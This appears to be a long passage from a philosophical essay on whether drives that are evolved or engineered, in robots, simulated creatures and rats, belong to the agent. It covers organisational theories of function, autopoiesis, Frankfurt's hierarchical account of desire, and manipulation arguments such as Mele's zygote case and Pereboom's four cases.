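Floreano and Mondada go further and describe finding the charger and returning to it in time as "sub-goals created by the agent itself". This is true only if the "agent" is the whole lineage. Every network kept the weights it started with, so no individual robot invented the goal of recharging. Each robot's drive was part of it, but like the rat's, the drive was in place before the robot first moved and was not a product of its own activity.

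### Creatures with and without a hunger signal

Floreano and Mondada did not test robots without a battery sensor, so they could not say how much the internal signal contributed. They suggested repeating the experiment without a fitness function, instead reproducing the robots that lived longest. In 2001, *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, by Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, described a simulation that had no fitness function and compared agents with and without an internal signal.

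Their world is a line of 900 cells, each with room for one creature. Patches of grass appear at random and last 20 steps. A creature sees only its own cell and the two beside it. At each step it can rest, move, jump several cells in a random direction, eat, or try to mate with a neighbour. If resting uses 1 unit of energy, eating uses 2, moving 4, and jumping or mating 20. A portion of grass supplies 200 units. If two neighbours both choose to mate and there is a free cell for a child, they have one and together give it 1,000 units. Creatures die when they run out of energy.

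The creatures also receive two signals from inside their bodies. Writing *R* for a creature's energy, the signals are:

hunger signal = (10,000 − R) / 10,000, with a minimum of 0

mating signal = R / 5,000, with a maximum of 1

A creature with 10,000 units has a hunger signal of 0 and a mating signal of 1. With 1,000 units left, its hunger signal is 0.9 and its mating signal is 0.2.

The genome is a list of 63 weights, one for each connection between the nine inputs and the seven possible actions, with left and right counted separately for moving and mating. A child takes each weight at random from one parent or the other, with a small random change. All 200 creatures in the first generation had the same weights, which made them instinctively eat grass or move towards it, try to mate with any neighbour, and jump away if they had neighbours on both sides. The weights on the hunger and mating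 signals all started at zero, so at first these signals had no effect on behaviour.

Burtsev and colleagues then suppressed the two signals in some populations and compared these with populations that kept them, at three levels of food. When grass had a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing in a given cell at each step, both populations died out. At 1 in 200, only the population with signals survived. At 1 in 20, both survived, and the one with signals grew larger.

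Creatures with and without signals differed in when they mated. Without signals, they followed three rules: eat any grass in sight, try to mate with any neighbour, and rest when nothing is in sight. The first two were instincts the researchers had supplied, and evolution added the third. With signals, creatures that were short of energy stopped trying to mate and looked for food, while those with plenty of energy mainly tried to mate. This probably explains why the signals mattered most at the middle level of grass. Parents use as much energy on a child as they get from five portions of grass, and a creature uses another portion's worth on ten attempts at mating. Creatures have enough energy to mate at every opportunity where grass is plentiful, but where it is very scarce, saving energy is not enough to keep them alive.

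Burtsev and colleagues present these outcomes as examples and do not report how often each occurred in repeated runs. They also removed both signals at once, which left the creatures with no information about their own energy. The experiment therefore shows that sensing one's own energy is useful, but not that the hunger signal in particular saved the population.

The parts of a drive can have different origins. Burtsev and colleagues wrote the hunger formula and chose 10,000 as the "optimal" level of energy, so the set-point was chosen by hand, like the engineered robot's 60. But a signal that rises as energy falls is a drive only if it affects behaviour. The hunger signal had no effect on the creatures' actions at the start, and selection made them respond to it. In the imaginary robot that got its 60 from artificial evolution, selection found the set-point, but an engineer wrote the rule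 that turns a shortage of charge into behaviour. In the Khepera, selection produced both the floor and the link from the battery reading to the wheels.

### Drives that nobody specified

These experiments undermine an assumption common among critics of machine purposes. Dreyfus, for example, thought that a programmer has to state a computer's goal in advance. Nobody stated the goal of recharging for the Khepera, and no part of its network checks whether it has reached that goal. Harvey calls such demonstrations existence proofs. If a machine made of known parts does something, then doing it requires no further ingredient. One working robot is therefore enough to refute the claim that every machine gets its drives from its designer.

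Floreano and Mondada installed the charger, the lamps and the battery sensor hoping that the robot would learn to use them, so one could argue that they put the drive there indirectly. This objection has some force, and later work shows how much an experimenter still chooses even when the reward itself evolves. But hoping for a behaviour is different from specifying it. In an earlier experiment, Floreano and Mondada had evolved the same robot to drive round a corridor, using a score that rewarded speed, distance from walls and straight driving. They thought a robot evolved with such a detailed score could hardly be called autonomous, because the experimenter dictates what it does. In the homing experiment they dropped the reward for straight driving, and the robot still drove in nearly straight lines. They also didn't choose that it would return with a tenth of its charge left.

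Bad judgements that build up behind a good instinct are a clearer example, because no experimenter would want them. If a simulated creature inherits a dislike of plants this way, nobody specified the dislike, and it defeats the purpose of the people who built the world. But the dislike is hardly the creature's own in the sense of serving it, since it teaches the creature to avoid its food.

The absence of a designer would not have satisfied Jonas, because he thought that a machine has nothing at stake. Other philosophers have raised the same objection to evolved robots since 1999. When the Khepera's simulated battery ran out, the robot itself lost nothing, and within seconds the next network was driving it.

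## 1999 to 2026: the view that only self-maintaining systems have purposes of their own

Around 2000, several philosophers and biologists took up Jonas's objection and argued that neither a designer nor a history of selection can give a thing purposes of its own. In their view, a thing has such purposes only if it keeps producing its own parts, as a rat does, and would break down if it stopped.

The version of this view that deals with functions is called the *organisational account*. Its supporters often trace it to Kant and, as *With Kant, Beyond Kant* relates, cite his description of a living thing as an "organised and self-organising being". Kant thought that people have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, but that science could never show that they do. In 2002 Andreas Weber, a biologist and philosopher, and Francisco Varela, a neuroscientist, argued that we can drop the "as if".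 They relied on *autopoiesis*, or self-production, an idea Varela had developed with the biologist Humberto Maturana in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of chemical reactions that produces its own components, including the membrane that holds them together. A bacterium, for example, uses the sugar it takes in to make enzymes and membrane, which allow it to take in more sugar. Sugar is only one molecule among many in a pond, but it matters to the bacterium, whether or not anyone interprets what the bacterium does.

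### A vehicle that loses nothing

In 2010, Ezequiel Di Paolo, an Argentinian cognitive scientist, illustrated what he thought machines lack with a simple vehicle of a kind that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had invented. It has a light sensor on each side, and each drives the opposite wheel. A lamp on the left excites the left sensor, which speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns left towards the lamp. If someone swaps the two sensors, the vehicle turns away from lamps instead. Its owner may say that it has gone wrong, but the swap does the vehicle no harm, whereas a rat rewired to turn away from the smell of food would starve.

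The battery robot falls between these cases, because with its sensors swapped it might drive away from its charger and run out of power. But a robot with a dead battery is still intact, as Jonas would have pointed out, and its owner can recharge it.

A more adaptive controller does not remove the difficulty. In 2000, Di Paolo evolved simulated light-seeking robots whose neural connections began to change whenever a neuron's activity left a certain range, much as Ashby's switches stepped when a magnet strayed too far. After he swapped the robots' sensors, they at first moved away from lights, but some eventually recovered and approached them again. This resembles an animal adapting to an injury, but the robots' neurons were stable when they approached lights only because the fitness function had rewarded both stability and approach. A different fitness function could have linked the same stability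 to avoiding lights.

Di Paolo also noted that the etiological theory of function applies to artefacts as well as organs. The evolved robot's 60 and the connections in his light-seekers both have a history of selection. If such a history made a purpose the agent's own, these machines would have purposes of their own, so anyone who denies that they do needs another account of what the rat has.

Di Paolo did not think self-production was enough either. In a 2005 paper he observed that an autopoietic system either keeps going or disintegrates, so self-production alone cannot explain why anything short of disintegration would be better or worse for it. A rat, however, looks for food long before her tissues starve. He therefore added a second requirement, *adaptivity*: the system must detect when its condition is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and act to reverse the trend. A drive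 does roughly this, so the battery robot has something like adaptivity, though it does not produce itself. A very simple cell might produce itself without being adaptive. Di Paolo requires both, so in his view giving a machine better drives could never, by itself, give it purposes of its own.

### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde ask whether a Khepera robot is an agent merely because it can move around an arena. They answer that an agent must meet three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

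*Individuality* requires that a system itself mark the boundary between it and its surroundings. An observer can treat a table, a lamp and a computer as a "workplace", but nothing about these objects makes them a unit. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every system needed an observer to pick it out, each observer would need another observer, without end. Some system must therefore make itself a unit, and an organism does this by continually rebuilding itself and its outer boundary.

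*Interactional asymmetry* requires that the system be a source of activity, not just something that things happen to. The paper compares a person who dives into the sea with a person who falls off the same cliff. Gravity and air resistance act on both bodies in much the same way during the drop, but the diver used her muscles to change the conditions of her exchange with the environment, from standing on rock to falling through air. An agent doesn't have to spend much energy to meet this requirement, since a gliding bird spends very little and still steers.

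*Normativity* requires that the system regulate this activity by a standard of its own, one it can fail to meet. Planets don't meet this condition because they cannot fail to obey the laws of physics. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but she isn't trying to achieve anything by them. A kitten warmed by its mother meets a standard of its own, the temperature it needs to survive, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food by a process that depends on its metabolism meets all three conditions.

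The rat meets them too. Both battery robots nearly meet the second, since each uses its own battery to drive to the charger. But Barandiaran and colleagues add that an agent acts as a whole rather than being prompted by an isolated internal module, and the part of the robot that subtracts its charge from 60 looks like such a module. The cells that sense a rat's glucose are also specialised, but they depend on the rest of the rat to stay alive.

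Barandiaran and colleagues think observers usually call robots agents because their parts hold together mechanically and because the whole does something a designer or observer finds useful. Neither reason satisfies their first condition for agency, though their regress of observers does not quite prove this. A robot's wheels and chassis move together, and a stone has edges, whether or not anyone is watching. The stronger point is that a rat has to work to keep her boundary, while a robot's plastic shell would stay in place even if the robot never moved again.

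On their account, a norm can come from outside the agent and still become the agent's own. A person picks up social norms from other people, but she internalises them and acts on them, and success or failure affects her. Their definition of agency covers any autonomous organisation, living or not, that adaptively regulates its exchange with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so.

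### Functions without ancestors

The same reasoning leads to a theory of function that rivals Millikan's. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) object that under selected-effects theories, to call a part functional is to describe its ancestors, not what it does for the present animal. They want a theory that explains both why the part is there and what it now contributes.

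Mossio and colleagues start from a candle flame. Burning wax produces heat, which melts and vaporises more wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and creates a current that draws in oxygen and removes waste gases. The flame therefore helps to maintain the conditions that keep it going. They call this circular dependence *organisational closure*, and think it explains how something can exist because of what it does. It also gives the system a norm, because the system must behave in a certain way or cease to exist.

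But nobody thinks that parts of a flame have functions. Mossio and colleagues argue that this is because all the chemicals in a flame contribute to a single pattern, so their contributions can't be separated. A cell, by contrast, makes a membrane, which keeps the concentrations inside it right, and DNA, which serves as a template for proteins. They therefore say a trait has a function if all three of these conditions hold. The trait helps maintain the system's organisation, that organisation produces and maintains the trait, and the system makes distinct structures that contribute in different ways.

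The rat's glucose regulation meets all three conditions. Her pancreas helps keep her alive, her body builds and feeds the pancreas, and she has many other organs with different jobs. This would still be true in the laboratory colony where selection had stopped maintaining the rats' set-point, because hunger still gets each rat to eat. The duplicate rat that lightning created would qualify almost at once, because its own body would start maintaining its pancreas and replacing the organ's cells.

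The battery robot meets the first condition if we count staying charged as part of its organisation. It fails the second, because an engineer or an evolutionary program produced the 60 and the chip keeps it without the robot's help. If the robot instead stored the 60 in memory that loses its contents without power, the 60 would send the robot to the charger, and the charge would preserve the 60. That would be a small causal circle, but the robot still would not make its own memory, wheels or sensors. The result is the same whether the engineer typed the 60 in or artificial evolution found it.

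Mossio and colleagues leave artefacts for later work, although they expect their account to cover them too. The flame may be the bigger problem. By their reasoning, it has goals and norms even though its parts have no functions, yet most people would say that a candle has no purposes of its own. Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity helps, since a flame doesn't detect that the wax is running low or respond to it.

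### Does self-maintenance end the regress?

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, which they revised in 2026, argue that the usual accounts of reward do not explain where it ultimately comes from. Standard reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Theories like Keramati and Gutkin's derive it from the distance to a set-point and explain the set-point by evolution. But evolution requires things that already survive and make varied copies of themselves, and it does not explain how the first of these arose. Giving an artificial agent a drive such as curiosity does not help, they say, because this only replaces one human-designed objective with another. They describe the norms of an agent whose reward function came from an engineer as "borrowed, not generated".

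Hamidi and Deacon think the chain ends in a unit that produces and maintains itself. A flame is self-organising, but it uses up the wax it depends on and so hastens its own end, whereas an organism works to preserve the conditions of its existence. Their model of the simplest unit that does this is Deacon's *autogen*, something like a virus that needs no host. It combines a set of catalysts that help to produce each other with molecules that assemble themselves into a container. Left alone, the catalysts would use up their ingredients and drift apart, and the container would stop growing. In an autogen, the catalysts also produce the molecules that form the container, so it closes fastest where the catalysts are most active and keeps them together. If something breaks it open near fresh ingredients, catalysis starts again and a new container forms.

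In their view, the autogen can succeed or fail at persisting, and this standard is its own because its own activity produces the arrangement that keeps it going. This arrangement can survive damage and repair, and pass to copies, before anything like DNA exists. Heredity therefore comes from self-maintenance, and it makes selection possible. The autogen is a theoretical model, and they acknowledge that they have not shown how anything similar works in a brain. They claim only that this kind of self-maintenance is necessary for agency, not that it would give a satisfying account of human agency.

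If the regress is about causes, the autogen only pushes it back a step, because its catalysts came from earlier chemistry, which came from the planet's history. Hamidi and Deacon write that the self-producing unit answers only to the second law of thermodynamics, under which ordered arrangements tend to become disordered. But flames and stones obey that law too, and Barandiaran and colleagues had already argued that universal laws alone cannot supply a norm.

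The autogen is more helpful for explaining what makes something a success or a failure. A reward counts as good because it brings the agent closer to its set-point, and reaching the set-point counts as good because it helps keep the agent going. If the agent keeps itself going, it may not borrow its standard from anything else. But then there was no need to go back to the origin of life, because the rat also maintains herself and the chain of reasons can end with her. If she inherited her norms from ancient autogens, they would be as borrowed as before. Hamidi and Deacon's history explains how creatures with something at stake came to exist, but what is at stake for the rat depends on her own present condition.

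Self-maintenance also doesn't determine an exact set-point. It makes glucose starvation bad for the rat, but she could probably live with a slightly higher or lower set-point, as the robot could run on 50 or 75. So the regress ends for the rat's need for glucose, but her exact set-point is still explained mainly by natural selection among her ancestors.

### Milk, hearts and self-sustaining fears

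Reproduction is a problem for this account. A rat's milk keeps her pups alive but does nothing to keep her alive, and making it uses energy she could have spent on herself. Milk therefore seems to fail the first of Mossio and colleagues' conditions, yet it surely has a function. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) answer in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* that parent and offspring can both belong to a single organisation that outlasts either of them. Milk helps maintain that organisation, just as the heart helps maintain the rat.

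This lets the account explain the function of milk by enlarging the "self" in self-maintenance. A mother rat who dies defending her pups would be maintaining herself only if "herself" includes them. This greatly weakens the account as an answer to whose drive it is, because its appeal was that it located the rat's purposes in the rat. Here it locates one of them in a family line, as the evolutionary theories already did.

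In 2016 the philosophers Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued that the answer turns the organisational account into an etiological one. This mother's milk did not help to produce her milk glands. Her own mother's milk did, by keeping her alive when she was a pup. So her glands have their function because of what earlier glands did, which is the kind of explanation the account promised to replace. They thought the same was true of organs like the heart. The current heartbeat cannot explain why the heart is there now; only the beats of a moment ago could. And if functions depend on the past, it is unclear why the organisational account should escape its own complaint that we learn nothing about the present animal from its etiological functions.

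That seems right about milk, but it is less damaging for the heart. Millikan's theory relies on the history of dead ancestors' hearts, whereas the organisational account relies only on the earlier beats of this rat's heart. The organisational account also requires the heart to be contributing still. Both theories can be called historical, but the second relies on what the rat's own body did, so it is better suited to showing that a drive is hers.

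Garson raised a different objection in his 2017 paper "Against Organizational Functions". He argued that the account assigns functions far too freely and that its supporters' attempts to restrict it fail. Suppose that a rat becomes so afraid of open ground that she rarely leaves her burrow. She eats little and grows weak, and her weakness makes the open ground more dangerous, which strengthens the fear. The fear helps to maintain the weakness that maintains it, but nobody would say that the fear is *for* keeping her weak.

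A supporter can reply that the fear must help maintain the rat, not just itself. This reply would work if Mossio and colleagues counted only contributions that an animal can't live without, but they count others too, because an animal can often survive the loss of a functional part by changing how it lives. They say that one kind of animal can maintain itself in several ways, which they call *regimes*, and that a trait can have a function if the animal's present regime depends on it. Living in the burrow looks like a regime, and the fear is indispensable to it. The account could exclude the fear by requiring that a trait make the animal more likely to survive than it would be without the trait. That would be sensible, but it would add a comparison with other ways of living that is not part of the causal circle.

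It is also unclear whether persistence should count as a norm at all. A flame "must" draw in oxygen only in the sense that it will go out otherwise. Calling this a failure is a further claim, and living things do not always put survival first, since salmon die after spawning. The further claim may matter little for needs, because a rat without food dies whether or not her death counts as a failure.

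### A machine that rebuilds itself

Machines so far have not had to maintain themselves, but an engineer might build one that does. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making robots out of soft materials with embedded sensors. Such a robot could detect a tear or a dangerous pressure, and would have to look after itself. Man and Damasio hoped that a machine at risk of damage might evaluate events by their effect on its own condition, and might even have something like feelings. In 2022 the philosopher Matthew Sims argued that the tasks researchers use to measure artificial intelligence do not matter to the machines that perform them. He recommended aiming for what he called *self-concern*, a system's tendency to bring about states in which it can go on maintaining itself.

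Being vulnerable is not enough to give a system purposes of its own, because a glass vase is vulnerable too. A soft robot that avoids sharp corners but relies on an engineer to patch its skin protects a body that somebody else maintains. Suppose the robot instead takes in sugar and raw materials and uses them to grow new skin, wheels, sensors and memory. Its parts decay within weeks, so it has to keep replacing them, and without sugar it falls apart for good. The engineer set its charge level at 60, and whenever the robot builds a new memory chip, it copies that number from the old one.

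| System | Does the drive help to maintain it? | Does it produce and maintain the drive's parts? | Does it make distinct parts with different jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Either battery robot | It keeps the robot running | No | No |
| Battery robot whose memory needs power | It keeps the robot running and preserves the 60 | It preserves the 60 but did not make it | No |
| Soft robot that engineers repair | Yes | No | No |
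| Robot that rebuilds itself | Yes | Yes, once it has replaced the original parts | Yes |

By these conditions the last robot is in the same category as the rat, although an engineer designed all of it. After a few months, none of the material she assembled would be left. The number 60 would still be her choice, but the rat's genes are also copies of something the rat had no part in choosing. Hamidi and Deacon should accept this result, even though they call an engineered reward function borrowed. They say that people could engineer a mechanism like the autogen, or natural selection could rediscover it in another material, and the norms it generated would be unborrowed either way.

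Biologists have already made something close to this. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled a bacterial genome of about a million base pairs from synthetic DNA and moved it into a cell of another species. The cell grew and divided, and its descendants made their proteins from the new genome. The researchers had copied nearly all of it from a natural bacterium, so most of the design came from evolution, but they added their own sequences as watermarks. The bacterium's enzymes help to keep it alive, so they have functions in Mossio and colleagues' sense, and it makes no difference that people put the genes there. The watermarks identify the genome for the researchers and do nothing for the cell. An engineered organism can therefore have some parts that serve it and others that serve its makers, and they can be told apart by what they do.

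Someone may object that the danger to the self-rebuilding robot is artificial because the engineer chose to make it fragile. This is a good objection to some designs. Floreano and Mondada could have deleted the rule that ended a trial at zero charge without changing anything else about the Khepera. An engineer could make the danger physical by wiring a charge sensor to a small explosive, but she could still remove the explosive and leave the robot working as before. The self-rebuilding robot is different because its parts decay if it stops replacing them, with nothing added to destroy it. The engineer is responsible for building a robot of this kind, but she can't remove the danger and leave the rest of the robot unchanged.

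She could still arrange what the robot has to do to survive. Suppose she owns the only supply of sugar and releases it when the floors are clean. Cleaning then helps keep the robot alive, and on the organisational account its cleaning routines could acquire that function. The robot's need for sugar would be its own, as the rat's is. But clean floors would matter to it only because of the engineer's arrangement, and if she left the sugar unlocked, the robot would have no reason to clean.

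### Norms from habits and skills

An account based on metabolism explains little about much of what people care about. A violinist can play badly without endangering her life, and the standard she fails to meet does not come from her metabolism. In 2009 Barandiaran and colleagues had allowed that an agent's norms could come from self-sustaining "psychological" or "cultural" forms of life. In 2025 Barandiaran and the philosopher Tiago Rama developed this idea, arguing that behaviour can get its norms from an agent's habits and skills. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes a series of kinds of autonomy, from that of self-maintaining protocells, through an autonomy of perception and movement, to that of human beings.

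A habit can maintain itself much as a cell does. Practising the violin, for example, keeps the fingers able to practise. Someone who cycles to work every day stays fit enough to cycle, knows the route and sleeps well, all of which makes her likely to cycle tomorrow. Her habits of cycling, sleeping and eating support each other, and a broken ankle can disrupt them all. If an agent consists partly of such a network of habits, disrupting it can be bad for her even when it does not threaten her life.

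This would let a machine have norms of its own without a metabolism. Di Paolo had suggested something similar, a robot that develops habits and acts to preserve them. The battery robot's preference for one wall socket might be a first step, if it led to a settled routine of routes and charging times, each of which helped to keep the others going. If its owner then moved the furniture, the robot would lose something its own activity had produced. But the robot's learned settings would stay on its chip for years without use, whereas the violinist's skill fades if she stops playing. A programmer could make unused settings fade too, but that would be a rule she could later delete, like the one that ended the Khepera's trials.

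The standards that an agent's habits produce can also differ from what is good for the agent. A smoking habit maintains itself through withdrawal, morning coffee and friends who smoke outside the office, and it may be as much a part of someone's way of life as cycling is. If norms come from habits, a day without cigarettes is a failure by one of the smoker's own standards, even though it may be good for his lungs, which depend on the older, biological kind of self-maintenance.

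## 1971 to 2026: whether it matters that someone intended the drive

Whether a smoker's craving is his own may also depend on what he thinks of it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed this idea in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. For Frankfurt, the source of a desire matters much less than whether the person wants it to move him. Critics replied with imagined manipulators who implant the desire and the approval together. These manipulators resemble the engineer, who, unlike natural selection, intended her robot to have its drive.

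### Wanting to want

A *first-order* desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A *second-order* desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt was most interested in the case where someone wants a particular desire to be the one that makes him act.

He imagines three drug addicts with the same physical condition, all of whom take the drug. The first hates his addiction and always fights it without success. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, may be torn between craving and aversion, but he doesn't care which of them he acts on. The third is delighted to be an addict, and if his craving began to fade, he would try to renew it.

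Frankfurt thinks a desire can be someone's own in a weaker or a stronger way. The unwilling addict's craving and his wish to abstain are both literally his, but by siding with the wish to abstain he makes it "more truly his own". A wanton's desires belong to him only in the weaker way. Frankfurt classes all very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, so the rat's hunger can be hers only in the weaker way. The same is true of the battery robot's drive, if it is a desire at all.

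In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He thinks the addict and that person may then both be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. On this view, the other person's intention does not reduce the addict's responsibility.

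Watson objects that a second-order desire is just one more desire, and has no special authority unless the person already identifies with it. Frankfurt's account also leaves out how people come by their second-order desires. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* want to have the desires that their rulers conditioned into them. Frankfurt had anticipated part of this, arguing that once someone commits himself decisively to a desire, there is no need to ask whether he wants to want to want it. But a skilled conditioner could presumably produce the decisive commitment too.

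### Desires with the wrong history

In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own only if she did not resist the way she acquired it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be able to think about this without deceiving herself or being prevented from reflecting. The philosopher Alfred Mele also developed a historical account in the 1990s.

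De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, quote two of Mele's later examples. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had mixed feelings about his cruelty, so he deliberately rid himself of them. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists erase her values one night and replace them with Chuck's. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, sees that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him. Her desire is as much her own as Chuck's is by Frankfurt's test, but many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killing and Sally isn't.

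On the historical view, this is because the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to assess her values and decide whether to keep them. This explanation does not depend on the psychologists' intentions. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is just as kind as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm makes the same change in her brain. She seems no more responsible than Sally. In a real case of this kind, a tumour near the hypothalamus leaves someone constantly hungry. She might well feel that the hunger is not hers, although nobody intended her to have it.

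A manipulator does not always make a difference to responsibility, either. Mele imagines Carl, who has resolved not to eat snacks for six months. Carl gets a few urges a day and occasionally gives in, though he could resist them all. Suppose somebody flashes hidden messages at him that cause about one extra urge a day, and he gives in to about one in twenty of these. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on which kind of urge led to it, since he could have resisted either.

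A drive that an agent has from the beginning cannot have bypassed its ability to assess its drives, because it had no such ability yet. The rat had none before her body began to regulate glucose, and neither robot had any before it had its 60. The historical view explains why it would be wrong to treat Sally's new values as hers, but it gives no reason to disown the drives an agent starts out with, whether or not someone chose them.

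### A goddess designs a zygote

In 2006 Mele published a case in which there is nothing to bypass. It assumes *determinism*, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of the universe and its laws, and works out that if she places a zygote (a fertilised egg) with a particular arrangement of atoms in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man who will bring the event about. She does so. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, is sane, well informed and self-controlled. He considers whether to bring about the event, judges that doing so is best, and does it.

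Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, sets out the argument that Mele builds on this story:

1. Ernie is not a free agent and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

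Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, points out that the premises show at most that nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible. They do not show that determinism is the reason, which they would have to do to show that determinism "rules out" responsibility.

Derk Pereboom, an American philosopher, reached the same conclusion in steps. *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation* (Usher, 2018) summarises Pereboom's four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists use radio technology to make Plum's reasoning more selfish, slightly but constantly. In the second, they programmed him to be selfish when they created him, but cannot control him afterwards. In the third, people in his home and community trained him to be selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary selfish man in a deterministic universe. Pereboom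 challenges anyone who thinks the fourth Plum is responsible to find the step at which responsibility appears. He finds none, and concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of the four cases.

These arguments have drawn two kinds of reply. The *soft-line* reply is that the manipulated person is not responsible but the ordinary one may be, because some difference between them matters. The *hard-line* reply is that the manipulated person may be responsible after all. Michael McKenna, its best-known defender, takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order, starting with the ordinary Plum, who does not obviously lack responsibility. He argues that if no step makes a relevant difference, the Plum with the radio does not obviously lack it either.

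In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer considers parents instead of a goddess. Suppose John and Mary conceive Ernie with the specific intention that he will do a certain thing thirty years later. Their intentions seem irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible for doing it.

### The argument without blame

These cases are about responsibility. The rat is not responsible for anything she does, but her hunger may still be her own. To apply Mele's argument to drives, we would have to replace his first premise with the claim that a drive someone designed into an agent is not the agent's own. If there is no relevant difference between design and natural selection, it would follow that the rat's hunger is not her own either.

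This new first premise is much less plausible than Mele's. Suppose Diana wants Ernie to eat a cheese sandwich at noon on a certain day, so she designs him to be hungry then. We may hesitate to blame Ernie for finishing the last of the cheese, but we wouldn't say that the hunger belongs to Diana. Ernie's stomach is empty, and the sandwich will relieve him, not her. Similarly, Sally now has the desire to kill, even if she is not to blame for it and her friends would say that it isn't really her.

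Pereboom's sequence has counterparts among drives:

| Pereboom's case | A corresponding drive | What regulates it from day to day |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists adjust Plum by radio | A technician constantly turns the robot's drive up a little by radio | The robot and the technician |
| Neuroscientists program Plum and lose control of him | An engineer types in 60 and leaves | The robot |
| Plum's community trains him | A laboratory raises a rat on sweet, fatty food until she wants more of it | The rat |
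| Plum is an ordinary man | A wild rat has the hunger she inherited | The rat |

An obvious place to draw a line is between the technician and the engineer, because while the technician is at work, part of the mechanism that controls the robot's drive is outside the robot. Fischer draws the same line for responsibility, as Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*. Fischer holds that Plum is not responsible while neuroscientists are acting on him directly, because the mechanism that produces his action is not his own, but that he can be responsible if they influenced him only at the beginning of his life. Buckareff goes further in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* and denies that a directly manipulated person exercises intentional agency at all, since the causal process runs through somebody else.

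But the technician and the engineer both intend the robot to have a certain drive, so intention does not distinguish the two cases. If the radio signals came from a faulty garage door, no one would intend the drive, but part of its control would still be outside the robot.

### Makers who would have adjusted the design

The best argument that intention matters concerns control. In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed that the source of an event is the earlier factor with the most dependable causal link to it. De Marco and Cyr explain that the link can be dependable in two ways. It is *reliable* if changing the cause in various ways changes the effect to match. For example, a champion darts player's choice of target predicts where the dart will land. The link is *stable* if it would hold even if the surroundings changed. A shot to the heart is a more stable cause of death than a shot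 to the leg, because someone shot in the leg might have lived if there had been a hospital nearby.

Deery and Nahmias suppose that Diana designed Ernie to steal a wallet. If she had wanted him to do something else, she would have made a different zygote. Suppose that just after Ernie decides to steal the wallet, his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets the wallet and walks away. In that situation his decision would not have led to the theft, but Diana would have foreseen the text and designed him to steal the wallet anyway. The theft therefore depends more stably on her decision than on his, which makes her its source. An ordinary thief's actions do not depend this stably on anything in his distant past.

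Deery and Nahmias therefore reject Mele's second premise as false. They later added, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, that determinism would not make Diana's perfect predictions possible in a world with laws like ours. An engineer doesn't need Diana's powers, though, because a robot with a set-point of 60 is easy to predict.

Usher emphasizes robust control, the kind a driver has over a right turn when she steers round an obstacle and would have completed the turn despite various impediments. For Usher, a person is responsible for an effect if she is the earliest source of this control over it, through something she did for the sake of her long-term interests. On this theory, Plum is less responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him. But Usher takes the hard line on Ernie, holding him responsible although Diana designed him. De Marco and Cyr think this is because the theory reduces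 responsibility only if the manipulator stays to monitor the result.

Suppose the engineer types 60, hands over the robot and takes a job abroad. She is the source of the number, since she would have typed 75 if she had wanted 75. But if the charge sensor ages and starts to read too high, the battery will settle below 60, and she won't be there to correct it. Her control over the level would have been much more stable if she had stayed.

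The engineer has very little control over where the robot is at three o'clock on Tuesday, which depends on how much it has been driving, which sockets work and the state of its drive. If somebody blocks the usual corridor, the robot takes another, much as Usher's driver steers round the obstacle. De Marco and Cyr mention a similar case from Hannah Tierney and David Glick, in which a mob boss orders a hitman to kill someone. The murder depends more stably on the boss's decision, but the hitman's decision is a better guide to how and when it happens. Likewise, the engineer's choice accounts for the robot charging to 60, and the robot's own workings account for each trip to the charger. The boss's order doesn't make the hitman's trigger finger the boss's, and neither of these facts makes the drive the engineer's.

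This sort of control also probably doesn't require a designer with intentions. Gideon Yaffe, whose view De Marco and Cyr discuss, imagines a prisoner whose jailer conditions him to be docile and another who becomes docile through bad luck. If the first started to rebel, the jailer would correct him, but nothing would correct the second. Yaffe thinks the first prisoner is less free because the jailer tracks and corrects him.

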